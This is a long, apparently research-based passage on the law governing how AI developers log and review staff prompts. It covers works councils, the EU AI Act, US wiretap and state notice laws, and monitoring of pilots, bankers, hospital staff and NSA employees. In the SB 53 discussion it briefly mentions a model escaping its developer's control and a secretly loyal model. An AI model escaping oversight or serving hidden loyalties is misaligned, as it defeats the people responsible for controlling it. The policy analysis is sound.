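German works councils have a right of co-determination over certain decisions, which means the employer must get their agreement rather than just consult them. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives them this right over the introduction and use of technical devices "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

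The Federal Labour Court has long interpreted "designed" to mean "capable of", so a system that records who did what and when can fall under the rule even if the employer doesn't intend to monitor anyone. In 2018 the court refused to exempt even ordinary software such as Excel. This broad reading makes sense because employees can't see an employer's intentions, and those intentions can change. In the earlier example, the director who wanted a list of engineers who barely used the company's models needed only a log that could produce one. Under German law, the works council could have insisted on banning such searches before the log existed.

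If the employer and the works council can't agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The committee's decision replaces the missing agreement. Meanwhile, the works council can ask a court to stop the employer from using the system. A developer that needed the log quickly would therefore have good reason to offer concessions, such as shorter retention or a ban on using the log in performance reviews. Any agreement must still comply with the GDPR.

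The right also depends on employees having elected a works council. They may elect one in workplaces with at least five permanent employees, but they don't have to. In a small Munich office without a council, data-protection law would still protect employees, but the company would not need the agreement of any staff body.

### Why the ChatGPT case came out differently

In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court decided one of the first German cases about generative AI and works councils. The employer, a global medical technology company, let staff use ChatGPT and similar tools voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). It published guidelines on its intranet. The works council asked the court to urgently order the employer to block the tools and take the guidelines down.

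The court refused. According to Bird & Bird, it saw no violation of the works council's rights because staff used the tools voluntarily and only through a web browser. It accepted that ChatGPT's maker might record who used the tool, when and for what. But the employer could not obtain those records, so any pressure staff felt from being monitored did not come from the employer. The browser could also record what staff did, but the company and its works council already had an agreement about it.

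Loschelder's *Keine Mitbestimmung bei Guidelines für den Einsatz von ChatGPT* (2024) summarises the decision as applying where an employer provides no AI infrastructure of its own. At an AI developer, nearly every fact that helped the Hamburg employer is different:

| | Hamburg employer | AI developer that logs its staff |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | An outside company | The employer |
| Whose accounts staff use | Their own | The employer's |
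| Who can obtain the records | The outside company | The employer |
| Can staff decline to use it? | Yes | Often not in practice |

The Hamburg court's reasoning therefore suggests that the works council would have a right of co-determination, because the maker that might record the prompts is now also the employer that could put pressure on staff. The right would probably cover metadata as well as content, since both can show how a person works. A promise that managers would never look at the log would not remove the right, because it depends on what the system can do.

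A developer might try to recreate the Hamburg situation by handing the log to an outside reviewer and giving up its own access. This would protect staff, but it probably wouldn't remove the works council's right, because the employer would still have chosen to record its employees and the reviewer would report suspicious employees to it. The Hamburg employer had no such arrangement with ChatGPT's maker. The Hamburg decision also came from a court of first instance in urgent proceedings, so other courts can disagree with it.

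### Consultation in France and agreement in Austria

In French companies with at least 50 employees, the employer must let the elected staff committee (the CSE) give its opinion before introducing new technology or a means of monitoring staff. The committee can hire an expert to examine the plan but can't veto it. CMS notes that if a company monitors staff without first consulting the committee and informing employees, any evidence it collects is unlawful. The same applies when a company starts using a log it created for data security to check on employees.

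Judges can also stop a project until the consultation is over. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, suspended a company's introduction of several AI tools. The company had started a pilot before its committee had given an opinion, and argued that this was only an experiment. The court found that employees were already using the tools, at least in part, so the company had begun to carry out its plan. A developer in Paris could not safely run a three-month trial of prompt-review software on its own researchers before consulting its committee.

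Austria gives staff more power when monitoring affects human dignity. In a comment published with Schreiner's report, the Austrian lawyer Birgit Vogt-Majarek says the employer then needs a written agreement with the works council or, where there is none, the consent of every employee. Nobody can authorise monitoring that violates human dignity. In her view, the German keylogger at least affected it. In an Austrian office without a works council, an employee who refuses consent could therefore keep their own AI use out of a content log.

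### The people outside the works council's remit

Germany's Works Constitution Act excludes managing directors from works council representation. It also excludes senior executives who can hire and fire on their own authority or who make important business decisions largely free from instructions. The executive in the earlier scenario, who runs model training, would very likely be one of them. The Act applies only to workplaces in Germany, so it gives a Munich works council no rights over the logging of executives in San Francisco.

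Under this exclusion, a company can still log executives without asking the works council, as long as it complies with the GDPR. But the works council can't use its co-determination right to demand that they be logged. An agreement might specify in detail who can open a junior researcher's prompts, how long the company keeps them and what counts as suspicious, while leaving out everyone with the power to order a secret training run. Both sides could sign it in good faith, because it would cover all the employees the works council represents.

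Larger groups of senior executives can elect their own committee, but it mainly has rights to information and consultation. Relying on it for this purpose would also be strange, because its members would be asking the company to monitor them.

A works council could still refuse to sign an agreement on logging researchers until the company committed to logging executives in the same way. Many researchers might then find the scheme more acceptable. But if the dispute went to the conciliation committee, the committee probably couldn't impose rules on people outside the works council's remit, so the company would have to decide to include its executives when it designed the log.

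### Software that judges staff under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds rules for software that reads the logs. The people who build and use AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk have to meet detailed requirements. These systems include AI intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers, to be used in decisions about promotion or dismissal, or to allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or character.

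Storing prompts in a database does not fall under this rule, because a database is not an AI system. Software that reads an employee's sessions and reports "Concern: high" probably does fall under it. A developer could argue that the software evaluates behaviour but not performance, and that the Act mentions both. This would be risky, since a system that can trigger an investigation may affect someone's career as much as one that measures productivity. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, such as sorting documents for a person to read, but it never exempts a system that profiles people, for instance by automatically assessing their reliability or behaviour.

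Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. OpenAI's software for monitoring its internal coding agents reads what staff write, but its purpose is to catch misbehaving agents, so it may fall outside the high-risk category. A company that started using such software to rate its engineers would change that purpose, and could take on all the duties of a company that had built a high-risk system for that use. This gives developers another reason to keep managers away from their security tools.

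A developer that builds high-risk review software for its own staff must assess the risks, document and test the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. When it uses the software, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the software's automatically generated records of its own operation for at least six months. These records could help an employee find out why the software had flagged her, but they would also add to the information the company held about her.

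Before using the system at work, the employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to it. This duty is weaker than German co-determination because staff don't have to agree. But it also covers offices without a works council and senior employees. An announcement to all staff that AI software reviews their sessions would probably be enough, so the company wouldn't have to warn a suspect each time the software examined their prompts.

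The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour, except for medical or safety reasons. A developer trying to find potential plotters might want to look for resentment or unusual stress. The safety exception is unlikely to help, because it concerns dangers to life and health rather than disloyalty. Under the European Commission's guidelines from February 2025, biometric data includes the way someone types but not the meaning of what they write. The ban would therefore cover software that infers anger from a researcher's typing rhythm, but not software that infers it from the wording of her prompts. Software that analyses her wording would probably still be high-risk, and the developer would struggle to show under the GDPR that it needed to know her mood.

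The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rules for high-risk workplace systems, including the duty to tell workers, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by that date are generally exempt from most of the high-risk rules until someone significantly changes their design. A developer could therefore install review software in 2027 and avoid the rules for a time, but replacing its model with a more capable one might well count as a significant change.

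## What limits apply in the United States?

An employer in San Francisco can usually log everything its staff type into its own AI models. No general federal privacy law requires the employer to justify the log, use it for only one purpose or delete it after a certain time. *Employee Privacy Rights* (2026), a law-review article, concludes that federal statutes "impose only limited constraints" on workplace monitoring. Most American employees also work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid, including something it read in a log. The limits mostly concern what an employer tells its staff and how it uses a log, rather than whether it may keep one.

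### Recording the company's own model

The main federal law is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) of 1986, which, as FindLaw notes, predates most businesses' use of the internet. One part of it, the Wiretap Act, makes intercepting electronic communications a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) sets out broad exceptions, which may allow a company to log prompts.

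Anyone may record a communication if one party has agreed beforehand, and employers usually get this agreement through a policy that staff accept when they join. People may also record communications they take part in. A company that provides the communication service may intercept messages when this is a necessary part of running the service or protecting its own rights or property. To guard against fraudulent, unlawful or abusive use, it may also record the fact that someone sent a message. This permission covers much of the metadata in a usage log.

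These exceptions fit an AI developer especially well. An employer that monitors email reads messages between other people, but when a researcher prompts the company's own model, nobody else is at the other end, so the company can argue that it is a party to the conversation. It also provides the service and has probably obtained the researcher's consent. The party and consent exceptions don't apply if someone intercepts a message in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong. A leader who started a log to find and punish whistleblowers might lose both exceptions, but that motive would be hard to prove if the company had introduced the log for security.

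Using software to read the log probably doesn't change this. In January 2026 a federal court dismissed a claim about a telephone service that used AI to transcribe and analyse calls to dental clinics. According to Covington's *Use of AI Call Center Without Consent Not a Federal Wiretap Violation* (2026), the court held that the analysis was part of the provider's ordinary business, and that using the calls to refine its AI was at least incidental to the service.

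Using outside reviewers carries more legal risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California let wiretap claims proceed against Otter.ai, whose software joins meetings to take notes. Dickinson Wright's *The Boss Is Watching. Now The Law Is Watching The Boss* (2026) explains the claimants' theory that such software is a third-party eavesdropper if it sends audio to a vendor's servers and trains on it. WilmerHale's *Year in Review* (2026) describes a similar case in which the court asked whether the vendor used the data for its own ends. A developer that sends prompts to an outside auditor as staff type them should therefore get the staff's explicit consent and forbid the auditor to use the prompts for anything but the audit.

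Consent can also be narrower than an employer assumes. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), an employer had told staff that it would monitor sales calls but would listen to personal calls only long enough to recognise them as personal. A supervisor then listened as a saleswoman told a friend about a job interview elsewhere. A federal appeals court held that her consent to the policy did not cover listening to that discussion. An AI developer that promises to read prompts only for signs of misuse could face a similar claim if a reviewer recorded a live conversation about a job offer. A recorder on a laptop is even riskier, because it may capture private messages that the company is not a party to.

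The Stored Communications Act, another part of ECPA, covers prompts already in storage. It restricts access to stored messages but exempts access that the service's provider authorises, according to the U.S. Code. The developer is the provider of its own model, so the Act does little to stop it from opening old sessions. Staff would have more protection if they used a rival's chatbot through a private account, because their employer could not authorise its own access to the rival's records.

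### States that require notice

New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. DBL's *Workplace Monitoring Laws* (2026) says that none of the three states requires consent. Maine joined them in 2026 with a law that was expected to take effect around 14 July, according to JD Supra's *Maine Sets New Restrictions on Workplace Monitoring and Surveillance*.

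| State | What the employer must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Give written notice on hiring, have the employee acknowledge it, and post a notice at work | $500, rising to $3,000 for a third offence |
| Delaware | Give one notice that the employee acknowledges, or a notice each day the employee uses work email or internet | $100 per violation |
| Connecticut | Post a notice of the types of monitoring and where they may occur | $500, rising to $3,000 for a third offence |
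| Maine | Give notice before monitoring starts, during job interviews and every year | $500 per violation |

New York lets employers give staff a very general notice of monitoring. The N.Y. Civil Rights Law section *Employers engaged in electronic monitoring* requires them to warn staff that any of their electronic communications may be monitored "at any and all times and by any lawful means". A European judge would probably find such a warning too vague to justify reading prompts. New York exempts measures that only protect or maintain a computer system and don't target individuals. That exemption might cover a spam filter, but not a log that lets reviewers investigate a named person.

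Delaware Code's *Notice of monitoring* protects employees in Delaware, so it doesn't cover a researcher in California just because the developer is incorporated in Delaware. Connecticut replaced its older law on 1 October 2026. The new law, the General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Electronic Surveillance of Employees* (2026), lets an employer monitor without notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect illegal conduct, a violation of the legal rights of the company or other employees, or conduct that creates a hostile workplace, and if monitoring may produce evidence of it. Employers must now explain this exception in writing to new staff before they start work.

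Maine also requires employers to get an employee's authorisation before installing data-collection software on the employee's personal phone or computer, according to the Maine Department of Labor's *Maine Employer Surveillance* (2026). An AI developer therefore can't secretly install logging software on a researcher's personal phone, even if it suspects that the researcher is asking another chatbot sensitive questions.

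### California's rules on data and automated decisions

California gives staff the most rights. Its main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, has fully covered employees since 1 January 2023. The law protects California residents and regulates, among other businesses, companies with annual revenue above roughly $27 million, which includes every large AI developer in the state.

The company must tell staff what data it collects, why, and how long it will keep each type. Employees can ask for a copy, correct errors and request deletion, but the company may refuse to delete data it needs for security. It may use the data only as reasonably necessary and proportionate for the purposes it disclosed or a compatible one. If its notice mentions only security, a director who used the log to choose whom to lay off might break this rule. An employee couldn't sue over that, because the law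 allows private lawsuits only for certain data breaches. The state's privacy agency or attorney general would have to act, and the fines are about $2,700 per violation, or about $8,000 if intentional.

Regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026 added a duty to assess the risks of certain practices, including the use of software that systematically observes employees and infers things such as their performance, reliability or behaviour. This probably includes software that flags suspicious sessions. Companies have until the end of 2027 to assess systems they already use. From 1 January 2027, they must also give notice, and in some cases an opt-out, if software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions about pay, promotion, assignments or dismissal. A developer can avoid these automated-decision rules by having a person with real authority consider each flag.

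California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill on automated management in 2025 but signed several workplace AI bills on 30 September 2026. The most relevant is the "No Robo Bosses Act" (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). From 1 July 2027, an employer may not discipline or dismiss an employee based solely on an automated system's output. If the employer relies primarily on a score or flag, a person must corroborate the decision with other information or the underlying data. The employer must also give the employee a written notice, and the employee can ask for a description of the data the system used.

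A reviewer who checked a flagged session against the employee's assigned projects would probably satisfy this law, but it covers only discipline and dismissal. The vetoed bill would also have applied to promotions and assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). A manager could therefore use a flag to deny a researcher a promotion without following the law's steps, although the privacy regulations might apply if software effectively made the decision.

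From 1 January 2027, a second law, AB 1883, bans AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotions. National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 3 Bills Targeting AI and Workplace Surveillance* (2026) reports that the law covers tools that collect information about employees' communications. Unlike the EU's emotion ban, it could forbid software that looks for resentment in the wording of a researcher's prompts. The law has an exception for safety, but its scope is still unclear. Both California laws also exempt some work under federal defence and national-security contracts, but only where federal requirements make the software reasonably necessary.

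Newsom also signed a ban on surveillance in workplace bathrooms and a law requiring employers to disclose when automation causes mass layoffs. A Connecticut law will require employers to tell staff about AI tools that they deploy on or after 1 October 2027 and use in employment decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Connecticut's Lamont Signs AI Law With Employer Notice Mandate* (2026). The federal government has challenged one state AI law in court, but Dickinson Wright reported in November 2026 that it had not yet overridden any.

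### Watching staff organise

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to act together to improve their working conditions, with or without a union. Employers may not interfere with this right, and Nelson Mullins' *Electronic Workplace Monitoring* warns that some monitoring may violate it. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the agency that decides such cases, has long held that spying on organisers is unlawful because it discourages employees from exercising this right. An employer can break the law even by giving staff the impression that it is watching them.

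Searching a security log to find out who supports a union would very likely violate section 7, but the log doesn't violate it merely because an organiser's draft ends up there. A union can usually insist on bargaining before the employer introduces new monitoring. Staff without a union have no equivalent of a German works council's right to approve or reject it.

The Act excludes supervisors, who have authority to hire, discipline or responsibly direct other employees using their own judgement. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that it also excludes managers who shape company policy. The head of a small safety team might therefore have no protection when helping colleagues organise. Directing AI agents would not make a researcher a supervisor, because the agents aren't employees.

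Much of what a content log could expose falls outside section 7. A researcher who confides doubts only to a model is usually not acting with colleagues. An open letter is a group action, but section 7 protects it only if it has some connection to the signatories' interests as employees. A letter about the automation of their own jobs would have a good claim to protection, while a letter asking the government to slow AI development for the public's sake might not.

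In October 2022 the NLRB's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, proposed that the Board presume a violation if an employer's electronic monitoring, taken as a whole, would tend to discourage a reasonable employee from protected activity. Even if the business need outweighed employees' rights, the employer would normally have to disclose what tools it used, why, and what it did with the information.

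Abruzzo's acting successor, William Cowen, withdrew the memo in February 2025. The memo set out a prosecutor's position that the Board had not adopted, so withdrawing it did not change section 7 or legalise spying on organisers. But the withdrawal made a challenge to a general usage log less likely unless there is evidence that the employer used the log against organisers. The Board can order a company to reinstate a dismissed organiser and pay lost wages, which a large developer could easily afford, but it can't fine the company for the violation.

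### Searching the log for a whistleblower

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives extra whistleblower protection to AI company employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Fisher Phillips' *Employer Guide to California's New Workplace Laws Coming in 2026* (2025) calls the law the first comprehensive attempt in the country to require safety reporting for the most powerful AI systems.

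The employee must reasonably believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as AI help with biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. A plan to gain political power through a secretly loyal model might not meet this definition. But SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety measures they publish. If a developer published a commitment to log everyone's use of helpful-only models and then exempted its chief executive, a safety researcher could report the exemption as a violation.

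Other staff must rely on general whistleblower laws. California protects any employee who tells the government, or a manager with power to act, about something they reasonably believe violates the law. New York also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Dickinson Wright's November 2026 overview described federal deregulation and no federal law on AI in employment.

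**SB 53 does not expressly stop an employer from searching its logs for the source of a report.** It bans retaliation and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Searching for someone who used that channel would defeat its purpose, and a court might treat the search as evidence of retaliation if the company later dismissed that person. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But if a leader identified her through the logs and only stopped inviting her to important meetings, she might never discover the search.

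Federal securities rules come closer to restricting the search itself. They forbid anyone from taking action to impede reports of possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Trying to unmask a source might count as such action, but only if the report concerned something like misleading investors, not just an unsafe model.

From July 2027, the No Robo Bosses Act will also forbid employers from using automated systems to predict whether workers will exercise their legal rights and acting against them for it. The wording appears to require both a prediction and adverse action, so compiling a list of likely whistleblowers might not by itself break the law. In the earlier example, a leader used software to pick 139 suspected critics for a layoff. At $500 per person, the civil penalty would be $69,500, though a court might not treat private doubts as the exercise of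 a legal right. State officials could also seek punitive damages, which might worry the company more.

### When courts and governments want the logs

A company may also have to hand over its logs in a lawsuit. Before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery, and can subpoena them from people or organizations outside the case. Companies may normally delete records on a routine schedule, but must preserve relevant ones once they reasonably expect a lawsuit.

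A copyright suit against OpenAI by *The New York Times* and other publishers shows how far this duty can reach. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered conversations that users had chosen to delete, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but in November the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

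Those conversations belonged to customers, but a court could make a similar order about staff logs if they were relevant to a case. A company that promises to delete prompts after six months might therefore have to keep them longer because of a lawsuit. This gives companies a legitimate reason to record less, since they can't hand over records they never made.

Staff also have reason to be careful about what they tell a model. In February 2026, federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled that Bradley Heppner, a criminal defendant, could not withhold 31 documents he had generated with Anthropic's Claude. According to Particle News' *US Lawyers Warn AI Chats Are Discoverable After New York Ruling*, Rakoff said that a chatbot can't have an attorney-client relationship with its user and that Claude's terms told users not to expect privacy. By contrast, Dechert describes a Michigan ruling from the same month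 that protected material a person without a lawyer had prepared with AI for a lawsuit. A researcher who asks a logged model whether her employer is breaking the law has an even weaker claim to secrecy than Heppner, because the company already has the conversation.

Governments can demand chat records too. Stanford CIS (2026) discusses a Homeland Security agent's sworn statement that appeared to treat ChatGPT prompts and answers as the contents of communications under the Stored Communications Act. The Act also restricts what providers may disclose voluntarily, but only for services offered to the public (*Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, 2010). This probably doesn't cover a model that only staff can use. A developer could therefore voluntarily give officials its employees' prompts without breaking this rule, which is troubling if those officials are part of a power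 grab.

Handing the log to an outside organisation might reduce some of these risks. In May 2026 a judge held that the software company Workday did not have to produce its customers' data on job applicants, because its contracts gave it no legal right to demand that data from the customers. Dickinson Wright observes that a clause written for data protection shielded Workday from discovery. By the same reasoning, a developer with no right to retrieve its log might not have to produce it, although a litigant could still subpoena whoever held it.

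Discovery can also help the employees whose sessions are logged. A dismissed researcher could demand the record of who opened her sessions and use it to show that her manager read a draft complaint the day before firing her. In Europe she could request much of her own data without suing, but in the United States, outside California, she may need a lawsuit to see it. Even then, she may find nothing if the company deleted its access records early.

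### The United States and the EU compared

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Some states require it, often in general terms | Employers must explain what they log, why, for how long and who receives it |
| Purpose | No general federal limit; California restricts use to disclosed or compatible purposes | Employers must specify purposes and may not reuse data for incompatible ones |
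| Retention | No general maximum; California requires companies to disclose the period or how they set it | No longer than the purpose requires |
| Staff consent or agreement | Accepting a policy usually counts as consent; unions can often bargain over monitoring | Individual consent is rarely valid; works councils must agree in Germany, and employers must consult staff committees in France |
| Remedies | Mostly small state penalties, plus retaliation claims with broad discovery | Access requests, damages, and fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

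## How do other professions record staff and restrict the use of the records?

American law leaves most of the rules for a usage log to the company that keeps it. Airlines, banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies have recorded their staff for years under widely different rules. Pilots tolerate the most revealing recordings, mainly because regulators and airlines have promised in writing to limit their use as evidence against crews. Bankers moved a lot of business to private phones that their employers couldn't record. FBI staff broke the search rules for an intelligence database more than 250,000 times, even though outsiders audited the searches.

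### Pilots and the gatekeeper

Airliners carry a cockpit voice recorder, which records the pilots' speech, alarms and other sounds, and a flight data recorder, which stores readings such as speed, height and the position of the controls. Both exist mainly to explain accidents. The voice recordings resemble the content of an AI usage log. Flight data is closer to metadata, although it shows in fine detail how someone flew.

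Under US federal regulations (eCFR), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not use cockpit voice recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences. The rule names only the FAA. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises new regulations, the FAA says it does not control how airlines use the recordings. AOPA, an association of American pilots and aircraft owners, states that federal law also forbids airlines to use them for discipline, but this seems to overstate the protection. American pilots probably rely mostly on their union contracts for protection against their employers.

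The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1387* (2019) lets an airline use cockpit audio only to maintain or improve safety, and only if everyone concerned has consented beforehand. The main exception is for checking that the recorder works. Britain has the same rule, and the Civil Aviation Authority's *CAT.GEN.MPA.195 Handling of flight recorder recordings* applies it to cockpit video too. Readings from the aircraft have weaker protection. An airline may use them without consent if, for instance, it removes names or discloses them under secure procedures.

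Accident investigators have separate powers, and the material they collect can be used in court. The global standard, as quoted by IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, reserves cockpit recordings for accident investigation unless a designated authority decides that the case for disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations. In 1995, an Ansett New Zealand aircraft crashed, killing four people. Police won access to the cockpit recording and prosecuted the captain, but a jury acquitted him in 2001.

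Airlines also analyse data from ordinary flights to find risky patterns before they cause an accident. The EU requires this for aeroplanes above 27 tonnes. The system must be "non-punitive" and protect the sources of the data, according to the EU rule as quoted by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA.

In the United States these programmes are voluntary, which gave pilots bargaining power. According to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), airlines and pilots' associations warned they would stop taking part unless the agency wrote protection into its rules. The FAA agreed not to use data from an approved programme for enforcement against an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline gives the FAA combined statistics and reports each problem it corrects. If an airline ignores a problem, the FAA can withdraw approval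 of the programme, but data the airline collected earlier stays protected.

Suppose an airline's software flags a flight that descended unusually fast. An analyst sees the readings but not the pilots' names. If the readings don't explain the descent, the analyst asks a gatekeeper, a pilot chosen by the union, who finds out who was flying and calls them. According to AOPA, only the gatekeeper can see the date, flight number and other details that would identify the crew. *Flight Safety and Monitoring Programs*, by the pilots' union ALPA, notes that in many cases air traffic control had told the crew to descend. The analyst gets an explanation, and the pilots' manager doesn't have to know who was flying.

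British guidance, the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, tells airlines to set out their rules for handling flight data in a document that management and crew representatives sign. The document should list the job titles of those with access and state how long the airline keeps the data and when it may lift confidentiality, which is for gross negligence or a significant continuing safety concern. Crew representatives also help assess the data. Once the airline has dealt with an issue, it keeps only a reduced set of data for studying long-term trends.

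Much of the evidence that this works is that pilots keep taking part. The FAA cited a demonstration project from 1995 that produced safety information unavailable from any other source, but the project was not a controlled trial. Smaller American airlines were slower to join, partly because pilots still feared misuse. By April 2026 the United States had 57 existing programmes and 12 new ones, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Seeks Renewal for Flight Safety Data Sharing Program* (2026). Unusually for a union, ALPA (2026), which represents more than 80,000 pilots, wrote in support of the FAA's continued collection of extensive information about their work.

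Cockpit voice recorders have sometimes kept too little sound to help investigators. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight, but the voice recorder held only two hours and had recorded over the event before anyone secured it. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) extends the recording time to 25 hours on newly built aircraft. The longer recordings will help investigators, but a leaked or misused one would expose more than a day of pilots' conversations.

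A promise not to punish people can also fail to protect them. AVweb's *Whistleblower Hearing Begins In United Cockpit Breach Case* describes a former United Airlines captain who says the airline fired her for reporting that a baseball coach had sat in the captain's seat during a charter flight. She had used United's voluntary safety programme, which collects reports, not recordings. Someone had also filmed the coach, so the airline could have learned of the incident without her report.

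Airlines now also use flight data for purposes other than safety, and aviation, the profession with the strictest limits, has had to keep fixing them. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) recommends that airlines protect crew identity consistently when they use the data for these other purposes, and adds internal checks that they follow their own confidentiality procedures. The changes apply two years after publication.

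### Traders' calls and private phones

Financial regulators want recordings as evidence against the people recorded, a use that pilots' unions resist. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, has applied since January 2018. It requires firms to record calls and electronic messages about client orders and about trades on the firm's own account, including conversations meant to lead to a trade, even if the trade never happens. Firms must keep the records for five years, or up to seven if a regulator asks. They must also take reasonable steps to stop staff from doing this business on private devices that the firm can't record.

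A bank's compliance staff review samples of the recordings. Regulators can demand the recordings, and clients can ask for copies of their own conversations. MiFID II doesn't stop a bank from using a recording to discipline a trader, but the GDPR still limits uses of a recording that are incompatible with the purpose for which it was made.

These records have been very useful in investigations. Traders at several large banks used online chat rooms to share confidential information about clients' currency orders. In November 2014, British, American and Swiss regulators fined six banks a total of about $4.3 billion, relying heavily on the saved chats. The records were less effective as a deterrent, since the traders shared this information on systems that their employers could read.

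Other bankers avoided the systems altogether. US rules require brokers to keep their business communications, but staff at many firms discussed deals by WhatsApp or personal text message. In December 2021 JPMorgan paid $200 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate American securities and derivatives markets. In September 2022 the two agencies announced penalties of about $1.8 billion against a group of Wall Street firms. By January 2025 they had imposed more than $3 billion in penalties, and the SEC alone had charged over 100 firms.

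The SEC found that the JPMorgan employees using personal phones for work messages included managing directors and supervisors whose job was to enforce the policy against it. Their motives were probably mixed, since clients like to text and a private app is convenient even for people with nothing to hide. Still, the missing messages made it harder for the SEC to investigate possible misconduct. Without an outside regulator able to fine the bank, the senior people who ignored the rule would have decided whether to enforce it.

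Regulators also have trouble keeping their own leaders' records. In 2025 the SEC's inspector general reported that avoidable technical errors had erased nearly a year of text messages from former chair Gary Gensler's government phone.

### Who opened the patient's file?

Hospitals log which employee opened which patient's record and when. A doctor may need a new patient's file within seconds, so many hospitals give staff access to a wide range of records and check afterwards whether they had a reason to open them. US privacy rules require hospitals to review these logs regularly and to penalise staff who break the rules, so the logs are meant to be used partly for discipline. Privacy officers usually review the logs, with software that looks for staff opening the files of relatives, colleagues or celebrities.

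Patients have little protection without a log of who has read their files. In the early 1990s, a Finnish nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues at her hospital had read her file. The hospital's system showed only the last five times a file was opened, and it identified the department rather than the person. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had violated her right to private life, because the hospital had not adequately secured her data or kept records that would let her prove who had read it.

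A log that nobody acts on may not deter much either, judging by the strongest experiment in the four fields. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) studied a large academic medical centre between January and July 2018. The centre's monitoring system detected 444 employees opening, without permission, the records of patients they were not treating. The centre emailed 219 of them that night, saying it had identified the access and that unauthorised access violates privacy. It did not email the other 225.

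| | Warned by email | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further violations | 4 | 326 |
| Average violations per employee, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

The centre held back all discipline until the trial ended, so the warning worked without immediate punishment. The delay also let unwarned staff commit hundreds of further violations, and the centre later disciplined them too. Everyone in the trial had already broken the rules while their work was being logged, and the warned staff seem to have stopped because they learned that a person or software was reading the log.

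The result needs some caution. The paper describes the trial as non-randomised but also reports that the centre chose at random whom to warn, and the trial's registry entry, MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, calls it randomised. The entry names Protenus as the sponsor, and a Protenus press release, *On-the-Spot Intervention 95% Effective in Reducing Healthcare Employees' Unauthorized Access*, identifies Culbertson as the company's chief executive. The difference between 2 and 40 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from one institution.

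The trial also provides little evidence about people who are planning something serious. Of the 326 further violations by unwarned staff, 313 involved the same patient as before, so many of these employees may have been following the illness of someone they knew. The centre also confirmed that every flagged access was a real violation, so the trial provides no evidence about how people react to false alarms. Most flags at an AI developer would probably be false alarms.

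More monitoring is not necessarily better. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey at one Taiwanese hospital, found that the certainty of punishment had less influence on staff's intention to follow the rules when they perceived more monitoring. The survey did not measure whether staff followed the rules.

Hospital audits fail when too many people have access to records and nobody checks the logs promptly. At a hospital in Yakima, Washington, 23 security guards used their logins to view 419 people's medical records without a work reason. The hospital paid $240,000 in 2023 to settle the case. The log could show afterwards what the guards had done, but removing their access to medical details would have protected the patients better.

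### Searches by spies and police

Intelligence agencies log searches because their databases hold other people's private messages. In September 2013, the inspector general of the National Security Agency (NSA) told Senator Chuck Grassley about 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused its interception systems. Several had spied on partners or former partners. On his first day with access, one man searched for six email addresses belonging to an American ex-girlfriend. An audit found the searches four days later. Another man listened to foreign women's phone calls for about five years. He came under investigation only after a woman he was seeing told a government employee that she suspected him.

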